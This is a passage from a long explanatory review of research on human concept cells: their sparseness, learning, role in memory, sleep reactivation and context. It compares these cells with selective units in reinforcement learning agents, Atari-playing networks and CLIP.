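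On a local reading, the second response could also be spillover from a closely associated item, as the weaker response to Whoopi Goldberg might suggest. Spillover should usually be weaker than the response to the main item, but when Rey and colleagues compared pairs of pictures of different people that activated the same neuron, the responses differed significantly in strength in only 14 percent of pairs. This makes spillover less likely as a general explanation, although the comparison included only pictures that had passed the response threshold, which would exclude the weakest spillover.

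The sparseness calculation is weaker evidence against a local code than it first appears, because it reaches dozens of items per neuron by assuming that the neurons cover everything a person knows. Waydo and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons might respond only to what is recent or familiar, which could be a few hundred items at a time. With 300 items and a sparseness of 0.24 percent, the average neuron would respond to fewer than one item. Millions of neurons would still respond to each item, which is compatible with the local code Konorski and Lettvin had in mind, in which many cells share the same preference. Magyar and Collins also raise the possibility that a neuron represents a memory of an episode involving someone, rather than that person.

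Other researchers argue for a distributed code, in which small differences in the firing of many neurons identify an item. Part of this disagreement is about measurement. A popular index of sparseness, from Treves and Rolls, doesn't use a response threshold. It divides the square of the mean firing rate by the mean of the squared rates:

index = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

Suppose a neuron fires one spike for each of 99 pictures and ten for the hundredth. The mean is 1.09 and the mean of the squares is 1.99, so the index is 0.60, a value typical of a distributed code. With a threshold of five spikes, the same neuron responds to 1 percent of the pictures. Magyar and Collins argue that the values of 30 to 40 percent obtained with this index can mislead because they may mostly reflect variation among the weak responses.

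The weak responses could still carry information. A fair test of a distributed code would remove each neuron's strongest responses and check how well a decoder could identify the pictures from the rest. It would also need several views of each object, because a neuron that responds to one photograph of a dog may be responding to the dog or to something else in the photograph. Many of the recordings that seem to support a distributed code included only one view of each object.

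A different proposal is that the neurons respond to regions in a space of visual features, which is like a map that places similar-looking faces close together. A neuron might respond to every face in one area of the map, whether or not the patient knows the person. Different photographs of Aniston would then activate the same neuron because they are close together, and Kudrow might be near enough to activate it too. This proposal would explain equally well why one neuron responds to both the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa, as both are tall.

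Visual features explain less well why a neuron would respond to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, who look nothing alike, or to a written or spoken name. The case of the patient who confused two buildings is also harder to explain this way, although both buildings are white and have curved, pointed shapes. Visual features also don't easily explain why the same picture, shown briefly, can activate a neuron when the patient recognizes it but not when the patient doesn't. But most selective neurons have not been shown to respond to names, so visual features could still explain many of their responses.

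The strongest evidence against visual features as a general explanation comes from the 2020 recordings. The neurons' responses were almost all-or-none, whereas the activity of a neuron that responds to features should vary with how well each picture matches them, as it does in the visual cortex. A decoder could distinguish people who activated the neuron from people who did not for 33 of the 35 neurons, but it could identify which picture of a person the patient had seen for only seven. When two pictures of the same person both activated a neuron, the strength of the response differed significantly in only 20 percent of pairs. The figure was 35 percent for pairs of a picture and a written name, and 37 percent for pairs of a picture and a spoken name.

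Thirty showings can still be too few to detect small differences, and a region with a sharp border on the map would also produce a switch-like response. Lookalikes could help distinguish the two accounts. Researchers who found a neuron that responded to Aniston could show the patient pictures of strangers who closely resemble her, along with pictures in which she is barely recognisable. A neuron tuned to features should respond to the strangers, while a neuron tuned to the concept should respond whenever the patient recognises Aniston.

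The setting in which an item appears could also influence these neurons, as it often does in rodents. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues tested this by having patients compare pictures in different contexts. Of 3,109 neurons from 16 patients, 597 varied with the picture and 200 with the context, and the two groups were largely distinct. This supports the view that most such neurons respond to an item similarly across settings. The share of picture-selective neurons, 19 percent, cannot be assumed to be typical of the brain, because the researchers chose the pictures by screening.

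### Where the cells are

The 2005 recordings covered four parts of the medial temporal lobe.

| Region | Responsive signals | Invariant across pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| Parahippocampal gyrus | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Amygdala | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Entorhinal cortex | 22 | 5 | 23% |

Quian Quiroga and colleagues considered these numbers too small to establish differences between regions. The parahippocampal gyrus had the highest share, but none of the eight signals that also responded to names came from there, and six came from the hippocampus. The later sleep study supports this difference, since a smaller share of selective neurons responded to names in the parahippocampal cortex than in the hippocampus or amygdala. So a neuron's response may generalise across pictures at an early stage, and across pictures and words only later.

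Within a region, neighbouring neurons usually respond to unrelated things, as the Putin and Taj Mahal neurons recorded on the same wire did. Finding a neuron for one actor therefore does not help researchers locate a neuron for another.

Concept cells may also exist outside the medial temporal lobe. Dornier, Reddy and colleagues report them for the first time in two other areas that contribute to general knowledge, in the 2026 conference poster *Concept cells in the temporal pole and the posterior cingulate cortex*. The temporal pole is the front tip of the temporal lobe, and the posterior cingulate cortex is on the inner surface of the brain, towards the back. They showed 27 patients about 100 pictures, eight times each, and recorded 1,146 single neurons, including 239 in the temporal pole and 134 in the posterior cingulate.

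The cells resembled those in the medial temporal lobe, but the ones in the temporal pole responded earlier and the ones in the posterior cingulate responded later. If this holds up, the medial temporal lobe is probably not the first place where such selectivity appears, and its neurons may get some of their selectivity from the temporal pole. The finding is still preliminary, particularly for the posterior cingulate, where only three patients had electrodes. The poster's text also doesn't give the number of concept cells in each area.

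Dornier and colleagues found no concept cells among the roughly 390 neurons they recorded outside the medial temporal lobe and the two new areas, including neurons in the frontal and parietal lobes and the insula. If 5 percent of these had been concept cells, roughly the share of invariant signals in 2005, the researchers should have found about 20. If the true share were 0.5 percent, they would have had a 14 percent chance of finding none. Concept cells are therefore unlikely to be as common in those areas as in the medial temporal lobe, but the researchers could easily have missed a small number.

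## Recordings from patients: how concept cells form and what they do in memory

A screening session shows what a neuron responds to on one day, but not when it began to respond that way or what part it plays in memory. To find out, researchers record from the same neurons while patients learn, remember and sleep, or while they use the same pictures in different tasks.

### Learning who belongs where

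A neuron in the medial temporal lobe can start responding to a second item within minutes. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, found this by teaching 14 patients to associate people with landmarks. In each pair, one picture activated a recorded neuron and the other did not. The researchers also made a composite of each pair by placing the person in front of the landmark, as in a holiday photograph. A session lasted about half an hour:

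1. The patient saw each picture on its own six times.
2. The patient saw the composites, followed by the single pictures.
3. The patient saw each person alone and chose the matching landmark. Steps 2 and 3 alternated for about 15 rounds.
4. The patient saw each landmark alone and named the person.
5. The patient saw the single pictures again, as in step 1.

One neuron in the hippocampus fired 13.1 spikes per second for a member of the patient's family but only 3.6 for the Eiffel Tower, close to its resting rate of 3.9. The patient learned the pair after seeing a composite image of the two once. From then on, the neuron fired 7.6 spikes per second for the Eiffel Tower, while its average rate for the other landmarks fell from 5.3 to 3.8. Learning could also extend a response from a place to a person, as when a mixed signal from several neurons that responded to the White House began to respond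 to the volleyball player Kerri Walsh.

Of 613 recorded signals, 51 responded to a picture before learning, and 21 of these (41 percent) came to respond also to its partner. In those 21, the average response to the partner rose from 1.44 to 4.06 on a scale based on each neuron's resting variability, while the response to the original picture hardly changed. Ison and colleagues call the rise in response to the partner an increase of 281 percent, but 4.06 is 282 percent of 1.44, so the increase is 182 percent.

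Patients needed a median of two trials to learn a pair. Averaging over patients who learned on different trials makes sudden changes look gradual, so the researchers aligned the recordings to the trial on which each patient learned each pair. With this alignment, the rise in firing was about twice as steep, which suggests that the neurons changed abruptly around the time the patient learned the pair.

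The test for new responses was more likely to detect a weak one after learning than before, because it used more showings afterwards (27 versus six for the Eiffel Tower neuron). Some of the 21 neurons may therefore have responded slightly to the partner all along. However, the researchers also required the response to the partner to rise more than the responses to other pictures, and the extra showings can't easily explain that larger rise.

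A more important objection is that an association is not a new concept. The patient already knew the relative and the Eiffel Tower, and the neuron already responded to one of them. Of the 562 signals that had responded to none of the pictures, only three came to respond more to a pair than to the other pictures. Learning therefore broadened the responses of neurons that were already selective. A decoder using the 21 neurons' activity could tell the two pictures of a pair apart 72 percent of the time before learning but only 56 percent afterwards, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

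Some neurons responded to researchers whom the patients had first met in hospital. This is better evidence that neurons can come to represent new concepts, although it doesn't show how many meetings were needed.

The neuron may not have changed what it responds to. The Eiffel Tower might remind the patient of the relative, and that thought might activate the neuron. A response that depends on such a reminder should come later than a direct one. The response did come later in eight of the 21 neurons, but Ison and colleagues found no significant difference in timing in the other 13. They conclude that these 13 had started to respond to the partner directly. But not finding a delay is only moderate evidence that there was none, and the researchers could not follow the neurons long enough to find out whether the new responses lasted.

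### Firing during learning and later memory

If concept cells help form memories, they should be more active when patients are learning something they will later remember. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, using 3,681 signals recorded from 13 patients. Pictures appeared one at a time in the squares of a three-by-three grid. The patient then counted backwards for 15 seconds, which prevented rehearsal, before tapping the square where each picture had been. A program adjusted the number of pictures and how long they stayed on the screen so that patients remembered about half of the locations.

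The researchers identified item neurons, which responded to particular pictures, and location neurons, which responded to particular squares. They compared each group's average firing for pictures the patient later placed correctly with its average for pictures placed incorrectly. Each effect size in the table is the difference between these two averages, divided by the standard deviation.

| Neurons | When firing was higher for remembered pictures | Largest effect size |
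|---|---|---|
| Item neurons, amygdala | 239 to 1,249 ms after the picture appeared | 0.36 |
| Item neurons, hippocampus | 531 to 796 ms | 0.33 |
| Item neurons, entorhinal cortex | 491 to 618 ms | 0.21 |
| Item neurons, parahippocampal cortex | No difference | – |
| Location neurons, parahippocampal cortex | 1,059 to 1,444 ms | 0.60 |

Most of these differences came after the initial peak of the response, at 250 to 500 milliseconds. The neurons therefore first reacted to a picture in much the same way whether or not the patient later remembered its location, but they differed in how strongly they kept firing. During the counting task, item neurons fired no more for remembered pictures than for forgotten ones, so the memory apparently did not depend on their continuous firing.

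Attention could explain part of the result. Forgotten pictures tended to belong to larger sets, and patients took slightly longer to tap them when they first appeared. If a patient's attention wandered, that might both weaken the late firing and make the picture harder to remember, without the weaker firing causing the forgetting.

It is also uncertain how many of the item neurons were concept cells. Mackay and colleagues expect most were, because earlier studies found that most such neurons respond to several pictures of the same thing. The share was much lower in the sleep study, which counted a neuron as a concept cell only if it also responded to the written name.

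### Recall without a picture

Concept cells also become active when a patient thinks of something that isn't there. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* tested this by building a short illustrated story for each patient from 6 to 12 pictures that had activated that patient's neurons. Patients studied the story in the evening and then told it from memory, and each picture appeared only after the patient had named what came next. In the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared, concept cells in the hippocampus fired about 1.5 standard deviations more than before the other pictures. Neurons in the amygdala showed a smaller effect, and those in the parahippocampal cortex showed none.

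Those five seconds include the moment when the patient says the name, and many concept cells respond to spoken names. To address this, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues measured time from the start of the spoken name in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025). Starting about 2.5 seconds before the patient spoke, a decoder could predict from the neurons' activity which of two people the patient would name, so hearing the name can't have caused that activity.

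Ison and colleagues describe similar results from an earlier experiment, in which a neuron that responded to a clip of *The Simpsons* became active again when the patient freely recalled the clip. Mackay and colleagues also cite neurons that were active while patients imagined the item each responds to most strongly. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), patients read sentences, and neurons selective for a particular noun responded again to a pronoun that referred to it. A word like "she" looks the same whoever it refers to, so these neurons can't be responding to the word's shape.

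### Sleep after learning a story

The story experiment continued through the night, with 40 recordings from 17 patients. By the end of the evening, patients recalled 98.7 percent of the items in the right order, and the next morning they recalled 93.9 percent. The researchers looked for signs that the neurons for the story's contents became active together during sleep.

The researchers divided the night into quarter-second bins, counted each neuron's spikes in every bin and calculated how strongly the counts of two neurons correlated. In slow-wave sleep (deep sleep), the average correlation was 0.039 for pairs of hippocampal concept cells and 0.018 for pairs of neurons that had responded to none of the pictures. The gap was larger during ripples (brief bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus), when the correlations were 0.182 and 0.040.

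These averages come from only 13 or 14 pairs of concept cells. All the concept cells responded to something in the story, so the comparison doesn't rule out that concept cells tend to fire together in sleep whatever the patient has been learning. A fairer comparison would include concept cells for people and things outside the story.

The researchers checked whether the correlations existed before the patient knew the story, using the larger group of selective neurons. Pairs that fired together during recall also tended to fire together in slow-wave sleep, a significant correlation (r = 0.20). The correlation between recall and the period before learning was just as strong (r = 0.22) but not significant, and it was based on 53 pairs instead of 110. It is therefore unclear how much of the joint activity in sleep resulted from learning the story.

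The evidence on order is easier to interpret. In rats and mice, neurons called place cells fire when the animal is in a particular spot. After the animal runs along a path, these cells tend to fire during sleep in the same order as they did on the path. Pairs of neurons in the patients also had a preferred firing order, and one typically fired about 10 milliseconds before the other. But this order matched the order of the story in only 11 of 28 hippocampal pairs in slow-wave sleep, which is no better than chance. If 70 percent of pairs matched the story's order and the pairs were independent, 11 or fewer matches would occur less than once in 1,000 such samples.

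The researchers propose a reason for the difference. When a rodent explores a new place, its brain can assign place cells to successive spots in the order those cells already tend to fire. But a concept cell for the patient's brother already represents him before the story begins, and nothing ensures that it usually fires just after the cell for whoever comes before him in the story. If they are right, concept cells may help store who and what an episode involved, but the brain must record the order of events in some other way.

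### The same person in different stories

A memory of meeting someone at the beach has to differ from a memory of meeting the same person at work. A concept cell could contribute to this difference by responding more strongly to the person in one setting than in the other. Hippocampal neurons in rodents and monkeys often respond more strongly to the same stimulus in one setting than in another.

Rey and colleagues tested this with nine patients, who learned two short stories about each of two people. Each story had a time, a place, a person and an event, such as spotting Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. In five of the 21 sessions, the repeated item was a place and the people varied. The patients went through the stories and then told them from memory, 10 to 15 times.

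Of 737 signals, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places. Only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories, and 33 tests at the 1 percent level have a 28 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. None of the 22 neurons that the researchers could also analyse during recall showed a difference between the stories. During learning, a decoder using all the recorded neurons identified the person correctly 84 percent of the time but the story only 46 percent, which is about chance.

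Patients saw the same photograph of the person in both stories, which could have made the responses more alike than they would be in everyday life. The recall results reduce this concern, because no photograph of the person was on the screen during recall. The people were also familiar to the patients, and neurons might behave differently for someone a patient has only just met.

Rey and colleagues suggest that the brain stores an episode by activating several groups of neurons together, such as the group for Jackie Chan and the group for the waterfalls. Each group would respond the same way in every episode, and only the combination would be new. This is compatible with the results of Ison and colleagues, who found neurons that gained a response to a second item while their response to the first stayed about the same.

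Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023) disagree, arguing in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* that single neurons can stand for whole episodes. Such neurons could be hard to find in an experiment with four stories. If each story activated one neuron in 1,000, the recordings by Rey and colleagues would include about three such neurons, but if it activated one in 10,000, they would probably include none. Rey and colleagues also measured activity mainly around the time the person appeared or the patient said the name, so they could have missed neurons active only at other points in the story.

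### Comparing one thing with another

A patient's task can change whether a concept cell responds to a picture. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021), twelve patients read a question such as "Bigger?" or "More expensive?", saw two pictures one after the other and chose the one that answered it. Of 61 concept neurons, 33 also responded to pictures that did not normally activate them, but only when the patient had to compare those pictures with the neuron's preferred item.

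One neuron responded most strongly to a tie, its preferred item, but it also responded to a strawberry when the patient saw the tie first and had to compare the two. On average, such extra responses came about 400 milliseconds later than responses to the preferred item. They disappeared in two control tasks that used the same sequence of pictures but did not require the patient to compare them with each other. In one, the patient counted red crosses that appeared between the pictures, and in the other, the patient compared each picture with a third item named in the question. But when the question named the tie, some neurons responded to both of the pictures that followed.

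The extra responses also depended on the kind of comparison. They were clear when patients compared the things in the pictures, for example by size or price, but much weaker and not significantly different from zero when patients only had to say which picture was brighter.

According to the title, the neurons represent relations, but each may simply have become active when the patient thought of the tie again. In that case, the neuron represents one of the things being compared, and the relation ("bigger than") must depend on other activity. The late onset supports this interpretation, because remembering the tie would take time.

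Bausch and colleagues found some evidence for the relation itself in 22 pairs of nearby concept neurons. When the patient had to compare the two neurons' preferred items, the neurons tended to fire one after the other, about 300 milliseconds apart, but they did not do this in the control tasks. This pattern could signal to the rest of the brain which two items the patient was comparing, but not which was bigger.

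The result is compatible with the lack of a context effect in the stories. A neuron for Jackie Chan can respond the same way in every story about him and still become active when a picture of someone else makes the patient think of him.

Changing the task more drastically produces more varied results. In *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, Donoghue and colleagues (2023) recorded from the hippocampus and amygdala of five patients during a picture memory task and then a navigation game called Treasure Hunt. Some neurons were selective in only one task, some kept the same selectivity in both, and others were selective for a different variable in each. Because the researchers looked mainly for responses to pictures in the first task and to locations and sequences in the second, a neuron that switched variables had not necessarily changed its preferred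 person or thing.

### Neurons for facts about a situation

Most of the neurons described so far respond to a person, place or thing. Researchers recording from humans have also found several kinds of neurons that encode facts such as "this is new" or "the rule has changed", which can be true whichever people and things are present.

Some neurons have fairly simple responses. Ison and colleagues mention earlier reports of neurons that signal whether a picture is new or familiar. The location neurons that Mackay and colleagues found responded to a square of the grid, though one responded to the whole bottom row. These neurons made up 8.8 percent of neurons in the parahippocampal cortex. In the amygdala and hippocampus, neurons that seemed to prefer a location were no more common than in shuffled data, so they may have been false positives.

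Single neurons can also represent the current task. The context neurons that Bausch and colleagues reported in 2026 are an example, because the contexts were five questions such as "Bigger?". Courellis's 2025 doctoral thesis, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, also describes neurons in the hippocampus and medial frontal cortex that stay active while a patient follows an instruction. Their activity lasts 10 to 100 times longer than the activity researchers usually study in short-term memory tasks. In these experiments, however, patients read or heard what the task was and did not have to work it out.

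Keeping track of other players is closer to what a game-playing agent does. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, recorded from hippocampal neurons while people used a joystick to chase virtual prey. The neurons encoded the positions of the player, the prey and a predator, as well as the direction of the player's gaze. But a single neuron's firing depended on several of these variables, so working out where the predator was would require combining the activity of many neurons.

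### A hidden rule that patients have to infer

*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment. Patients learned whether to press a left or right button for each of four pictures. The correct answers depended on a context that patients could neither see nor read, and which changed without warning every 15 to 32 trials. Each change reversed all four answers.

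A patient who understood this could make one mistake after a change and then answer correctly for the other three pictures, instead of having to learn each new answer separately. According to Courellis, three patients were already making this inference before the researchers explained the rule in a break of about four minutes, five began to make it only after the explanation, and four didn't make it even then.

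The recordings included 2,694 neurons from six brain areas. The activity of 54 percent of them varied significantly with the context, the correct button, the size of the reward or some combination of these. But the analysis tested seven effects for each neuron at the 5 percent level. If the tests are independent, about 30 percent of neurons would show at least one significant effect by chance.

A neuron can also differ in average activity between the two contexts without separating them well, just as the Capture the Flag agent's units can. With enough trials, even a slight difference is statistically significant.

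Courellis and colleagues therefore studied how groups of neurons represented the context. They trained a linear classifier to tell the contexts apart in some of the task's conditions, and called the representation abstract if the classifier also worked in conditions it had not been trained on. A made-up example with two neurons shows how the classifier can work even when neither neuron is enough by itself.

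| Picture and context | Spikes from neuron 1 | Spikes from neuron 2 | 2 × neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A, context 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Picture A, context 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Picture B, context 1 | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| Picture B, context 2 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

No single threshold on either neuron's firing separates the contexts for both pictures. For instance, neuron 1 fires more for picture B in context 1 than for picture A in context 2. But a classifier trained only on picture A could use the sum in the last column with a threshold of 4.5, and it would also identify the context correctly for picture B. This works because the change of context has the same effect on the two neurons for both pictures. If the effect were reversed for picture B, the same classifier would misidentify the context for picture B every time.

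In the patients, only the hippocampus represented the context and other task variables in this abstract form at the same time. It did so only in sessions where patients made the inference, and the abstract form of the context was also absent on trials where they made mistakes. Patients developed similar representations whether they learned the rule from experience or from the explanation.

The share of neurons that varied with the context did not differ significantly between the two kinds of session. The sessions differed in the combined pattern of the neurons' responses, which is evidence for a code spread across a population rather than for a "context neuron". However, the researchers recorded an average of only about 14 hippocampal neurons per session, so they partly constructed this population by combining neurons from different patients and sessions as if they had recorded them all at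 once.

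## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Jaderberg and colleagues compared their flag unit with concept cells that other researchers had described, and did not record any neurons themselves. A more direct method is to give a network and a brain the same task or pictures and check whether their activity varies together. Several research groups have done this, though mostly with brain areas outside the medial temporal lobe.

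### Networks and brains on the same task

Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, scanned six people as they played the Atari games Pong, Space Invaders and Enduro, a driving game. Each person played for four and a half hours in total. The researchers compared the scans with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each possible action from the pixels on the screen. The network had learned the games without any data from the players.

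The researchers fed the network the frames each person had seen and recorded the activity of its four hidden layers. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain many neurons. For each voxel, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the network's activity to the voxel's signal, then tested it on gameplay they had not used in the fitting. These sums predicted activity along the dorsal visual pathway, which processes where objects are, and in the posterior parietal cortex, which links perception to movement. Predictions were less accurate along the ventral pathway, which leads into the temporal lobe.

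Any network that processes images might predict some of this activity, so Cross and colleagues ran the same analysis with a DQN trained on one of the other games and with a network that had learned to represent the frames without actions or rewards. In five of the six players, the DQN trained on the game being played predicted the activity better than either control. Part of the match therefore seems to depend on learning what matters in that game.

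Some of the network's features were also insensitive to irrelevant changes in the image. In Enduro, the time of day and the weather change the colour of much of the screen but barely affect how a player should steer. Filters that were insensitive to these changes were relatively better at predicting activity in the parietal cortex than in early visual areas. The parietal cortex apparently shows a form of invariance, responding similarly to scenes that look different but call for the same action.

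One filter detected cars and the sides of the road, and it was among the best predictors of brain activity in all six players. Another detected the score at the bottom of the screen, and it was among the worst predictors in five of them. The score changes when the player earns reward, but it doesn't help the player steer. A symbol on the flag display does help a player decide what to do, so a unit that detects it could still have a counterpart in the brain. But the score filter shows that a trained network can have a unit that detects something on the display and yet predicts little of a player's brain activity.

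A voxel combines the activity of many neurons, and a filter combines the activity of many units, so this method could not have detected a cell that responds to one thing. Cross and colleagues also didn't include the hippocampus or the amygdala among the twelve brain regions they analysed in detail.

Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, recorded individual neurons, but in mice. Each mouse used a joystick to move an object to the centre of a small arena and received a drop of water when the object arrived. They also trained agents on a simulated version of the task, using 1,620 combinations of network design and training settings. They looked for units whose activity followed either the value of the object's position (how soon the reward was likely to come) or the agent's policy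 (which way it tended to move from there). Agents that performed well had many units of both kinds.

Suhaimi and colleagues found the closest match in the mouse's posterior parietal cortex, but single neurons gave only modest support for it. Across all the recorded regions, 22.9 percent of the neurons tuned to the object's position counted as value neurons, compared with 17.9 percent expected by chance. Of the neurons that varied with the task, 74 percent responded to a combination of variables, such as the object's position and its speed. These neurons are more like the mixed units found in many networks than like a unit that is active only when a teammate has the flag. The researchers imaged six areas of the cortex but not the hippocampus.

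### Artificial units that respond to faces and names

The artificial units most like concept cells are in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained without reward on pictures and their captions from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and training made their outputs similar for a picture and its own caption. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined units in the image network.

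Goh and colleagues' main example is a unit that responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". They compare it with the neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of Halle Berry and to her written name. Another unit responds to the series *Friends* and to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. Of 50 units sampled from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76 percent interpretable, although many of these responded to something broader than a person, such as a region, an emotion or a style of art.

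The researchers studied the unit for Donald Trump most closely, labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90 percent of the images that took its activation above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. This figure is the unit's precision at a very high threshold, so, as with the butterfly detector in AlexNet, it doesn't show how many pictures of Trump fall below that threshold. The unit also responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. By contrast, when a concept cell responds to two people, the two responses usually don't differ significantly in strength.

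Goh and colleagues report that CLIP represents the vast majority of people through combinations of units rather than a dedicated unit for each person. Trump is the only person for whom they found a unit in every version of the model. OpenAI says in *multimodal neurons* that CLIP can often tell when a photograph shows San Francisco, but that the researchers could not find a San Francisco unit. So even a network with many concept-like units can store a familiar concept in some other way.

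Responding to written words can also cause mistakes. When the researchers wrote "iPod" over a picture of a meerkat, the model classified it as an iPod with 95.5 percent confidence. A patient's concept cell may respond to both a thing and its name, but the patient can still tell a meerkat from a written word. Responding alike to a symbol and what it stands for is useful only if the rest of the system can tell them apart when necessary.

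These units show that an artificial unit can respond to photographs, drawings and words with the same meaning. They are weaker evidence for the comparison with reinforcement learning agents, because training on captions directly pushed CLIP to connect a person's appearance with their name. Goh and colleagues avoid calling their units "concept neurons" because they think the term might encourage people to read too much into them. They prefer to compare the units with topics, which group things that often occur in the same context.

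### The closest comparisons with medial temporal neurons

A brief search turned up no study that compared the units of a reinforcement learning agent with single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe. The closest is *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022), which compares human and monkey neurons with a network trained on labelled photographs to recognise faces. Wang and colleagues gave the network 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and found units in every layer whose average activity differed significantly between celebrities. Some of these units responded especially strongly to one celebrity and others to several, as neurons in patients also do.

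They then compared how the network and the neurons responded to the same pictures, and reported that the two represented facial features in a similar way. This supports the view that at least some medial temporal neurons respond to regions in a space of visual features. But concept cells also respond to names, which can't be expected of a network trained only on faces. The network's units could also distinguish between a different set of 50 people, so they seem to have learned features that are useful for telling faces apart in general, not only for identifying the original 50.

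Reinforcement learning agents have been compared with concept cells only indirectly. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* describes a test of whether the LSTM units of navigating agents respond to places and landmarks, as some cells in the hippocampus and neocortex do. The review *On the need for abstract, deep reinforcement learning models in neuroscience* (2026) describes a network trained with reward in which some units came to resemble neurons that encode economic value in monkeys. It also describes artificial units that resemble grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations. Those units appeared when a network learned to track its own position, and an agent built on that network could navigate well. None of the units in these papers corresponds to a neuron that responds to a particular person.

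### The flag unit and concept cells, point by point

The table compares the best-documented flag unit, the one for a teammate holding the enemy flag, with concept cells in patients.

| Point of comparison | Teammate-flag unit | Concept cells |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers found them | They chose a fact and searched for the unit that best predicted it | They recorded whatever neurons were near an electrode and searched for pictures that activated them |
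| Share of units sampled | The whole hidden state of one agent | About 42 neurons per session, out of perhaps a billion |
| Alternatives tested | At most 200 yes-or-no facts about one game | About 100 pictures per screening session |
| What they represent | A current state of affairs | A person, place or thing |
| Invariance | Across random maps; no separate tests of the visual cues | Across pictures, and often across written and spoken names |
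| Activity when the thing is out of sight | Probably, but the screen still displays flag status | Yes, including seconds before a patient names the item from memory |
| Number of cells per item | At least one | Up to a few million |
| Speed of learning | Appeared by about 200,000 games | A new association can form within minutes |
| Role in action or memory | Untested | Firing is related to later memory, but the recordings don't show that it is needed |

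The difference in sampling affects what it means to find a selective cell. If an agent had 500 hidden units and exactly one flag unit, a researcher who recorded 42 units at random would have an 8.4 percent chance of including it. In patients, about eight of the 42 neurons recorded in a session respond to at least one of the pictures, so there must be many selective neurons in the region. The flag unit may be the only one of its kind in its network, and researchers probably would not have noticed it without searching every unit.

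Searching every unit also makes chance matches more likely. If a billion neurons each ranked 87 pictures in a random order, about 9,400 would put any given set of three pictures at the top. The flag unit had to be accurate over 450,000 steps of play, so it is unlikely to be a chance match. It could still be responding to a cue that always accompanies the flag, such as a symbol on the screen.

The tests of selectivity are not interchangeable. If one picture in 100 showed Jennifer Aniston, even a neuron that never fires would pass the 97 percent accuracy test, because silence would be the correct response to the other 99. A fair comparison of a unit and a neuron would require the same measure for both, such as the area under the ROC curve, with an equal number of items.

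A deeper difference is that the flag unit represents a statement about the game, while the Jennifer Aniston neuron represents a person. The unit should be active only when the statement "My teammate has the flag" is true, so activity at any other time is an error. The neuron fires when the patient sees Aniston or merely thinks about her, so firing in her absence is not an error.

The fact that a teammate has the flag also combines two things and a relation between them. If the brain represented this fact only with concept cells, one group of neurons would respond to the teammate and another to the flag. But both groups would also be active when the teammate was standing beside the flag, so something else would have to distinguish holding the flag from being near it. The agent's unit represents the whole fact, including the relation. A closer artificial counterpart of the Aniston neuron would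 be a unit that responds to the teammate whether or not they have the flag, and Jaderberg and colleagues don't report one.

The agent's display affects the comparison of both invariance and activity when the thing itself is absent. A flag symbol resembles a name, because an agent has to learn what it stands for. But patients saw names and pictures separately, while the agent usually received the symbol whenever the situation occurred. A teammate who is out of sight is also a weaker test than free recall, because the display may still show the flag's status, while a patient recalling a story sees nothing that indicates who comes next.

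The agent also had far fewer possibilities to distinguish than a person does. Jaderberg and colleagues classed each flag as at its base, held by a player or stray. The enemy flag has four possible states because either the agent or its teammate can hold it, and the agent's own flag has three if we don't distinguish between the two opponents. That makes 12 combinations, which four yes-or-no units could represent. A person may know 20,000 people, places and things. A sparse code helps a brain store that many items without confusing them, but a network that has to represent two flags hardly needs one.

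Both the agent and people learn at more than one speed. In Caltech's *What Neural Networks Playing Video Games Teach Us About Our Own Brains*, Cross says that a DQN needs days of non-stop play to learn an Atari game that people can learn in minutes. He adds that development has already shaped the human brain to locate objects, while the network has to learn this from scratch. Concept cells that acquire a new association within minutes also build on earlier learning, because the patient already knows both the person and the landmark. The fairest comparison would therefore be between a patient who learns a new pair and a fully trained agent that learns something new within a single game, rather than between a few minutes and 200,000 games. Nobody has looked for learning within a single game in the flag units.

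There is limited evidence about what either the artificial neurons or concept cells do. Jaderberg and colleagues write in their closing discussion that the compressed representation of the game "enabled" agents to carry out complex behaviour, but they didn't alter any of the selective units. Researchers didn't switch concept cells on or off either, although the recordings link the cells' firing to later memory.

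### The case for the analogy

The best argument for the analogy is that both kinds of neuron make an abstract fact easy to read from their activity. The pixels that show a teammate with the flag vary with the map, distance and viewing angle, but the agent's network reduces them to a single number that can be compared with a threshold. The brain does something similar with photographs of Jennifer Aniston. In both cases, the result omits most of the image's detail but matters for what the agent or person does next.

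Nobody gave the agent a label saying who had the flag, and the unit became highly selective only late in training, so its selectivity probably wasn't an accident of the starting weights. The saliency maps suggest that one of the other flag units had at least rudimentary invariance, because it was sensitive to both the opponents and the display.

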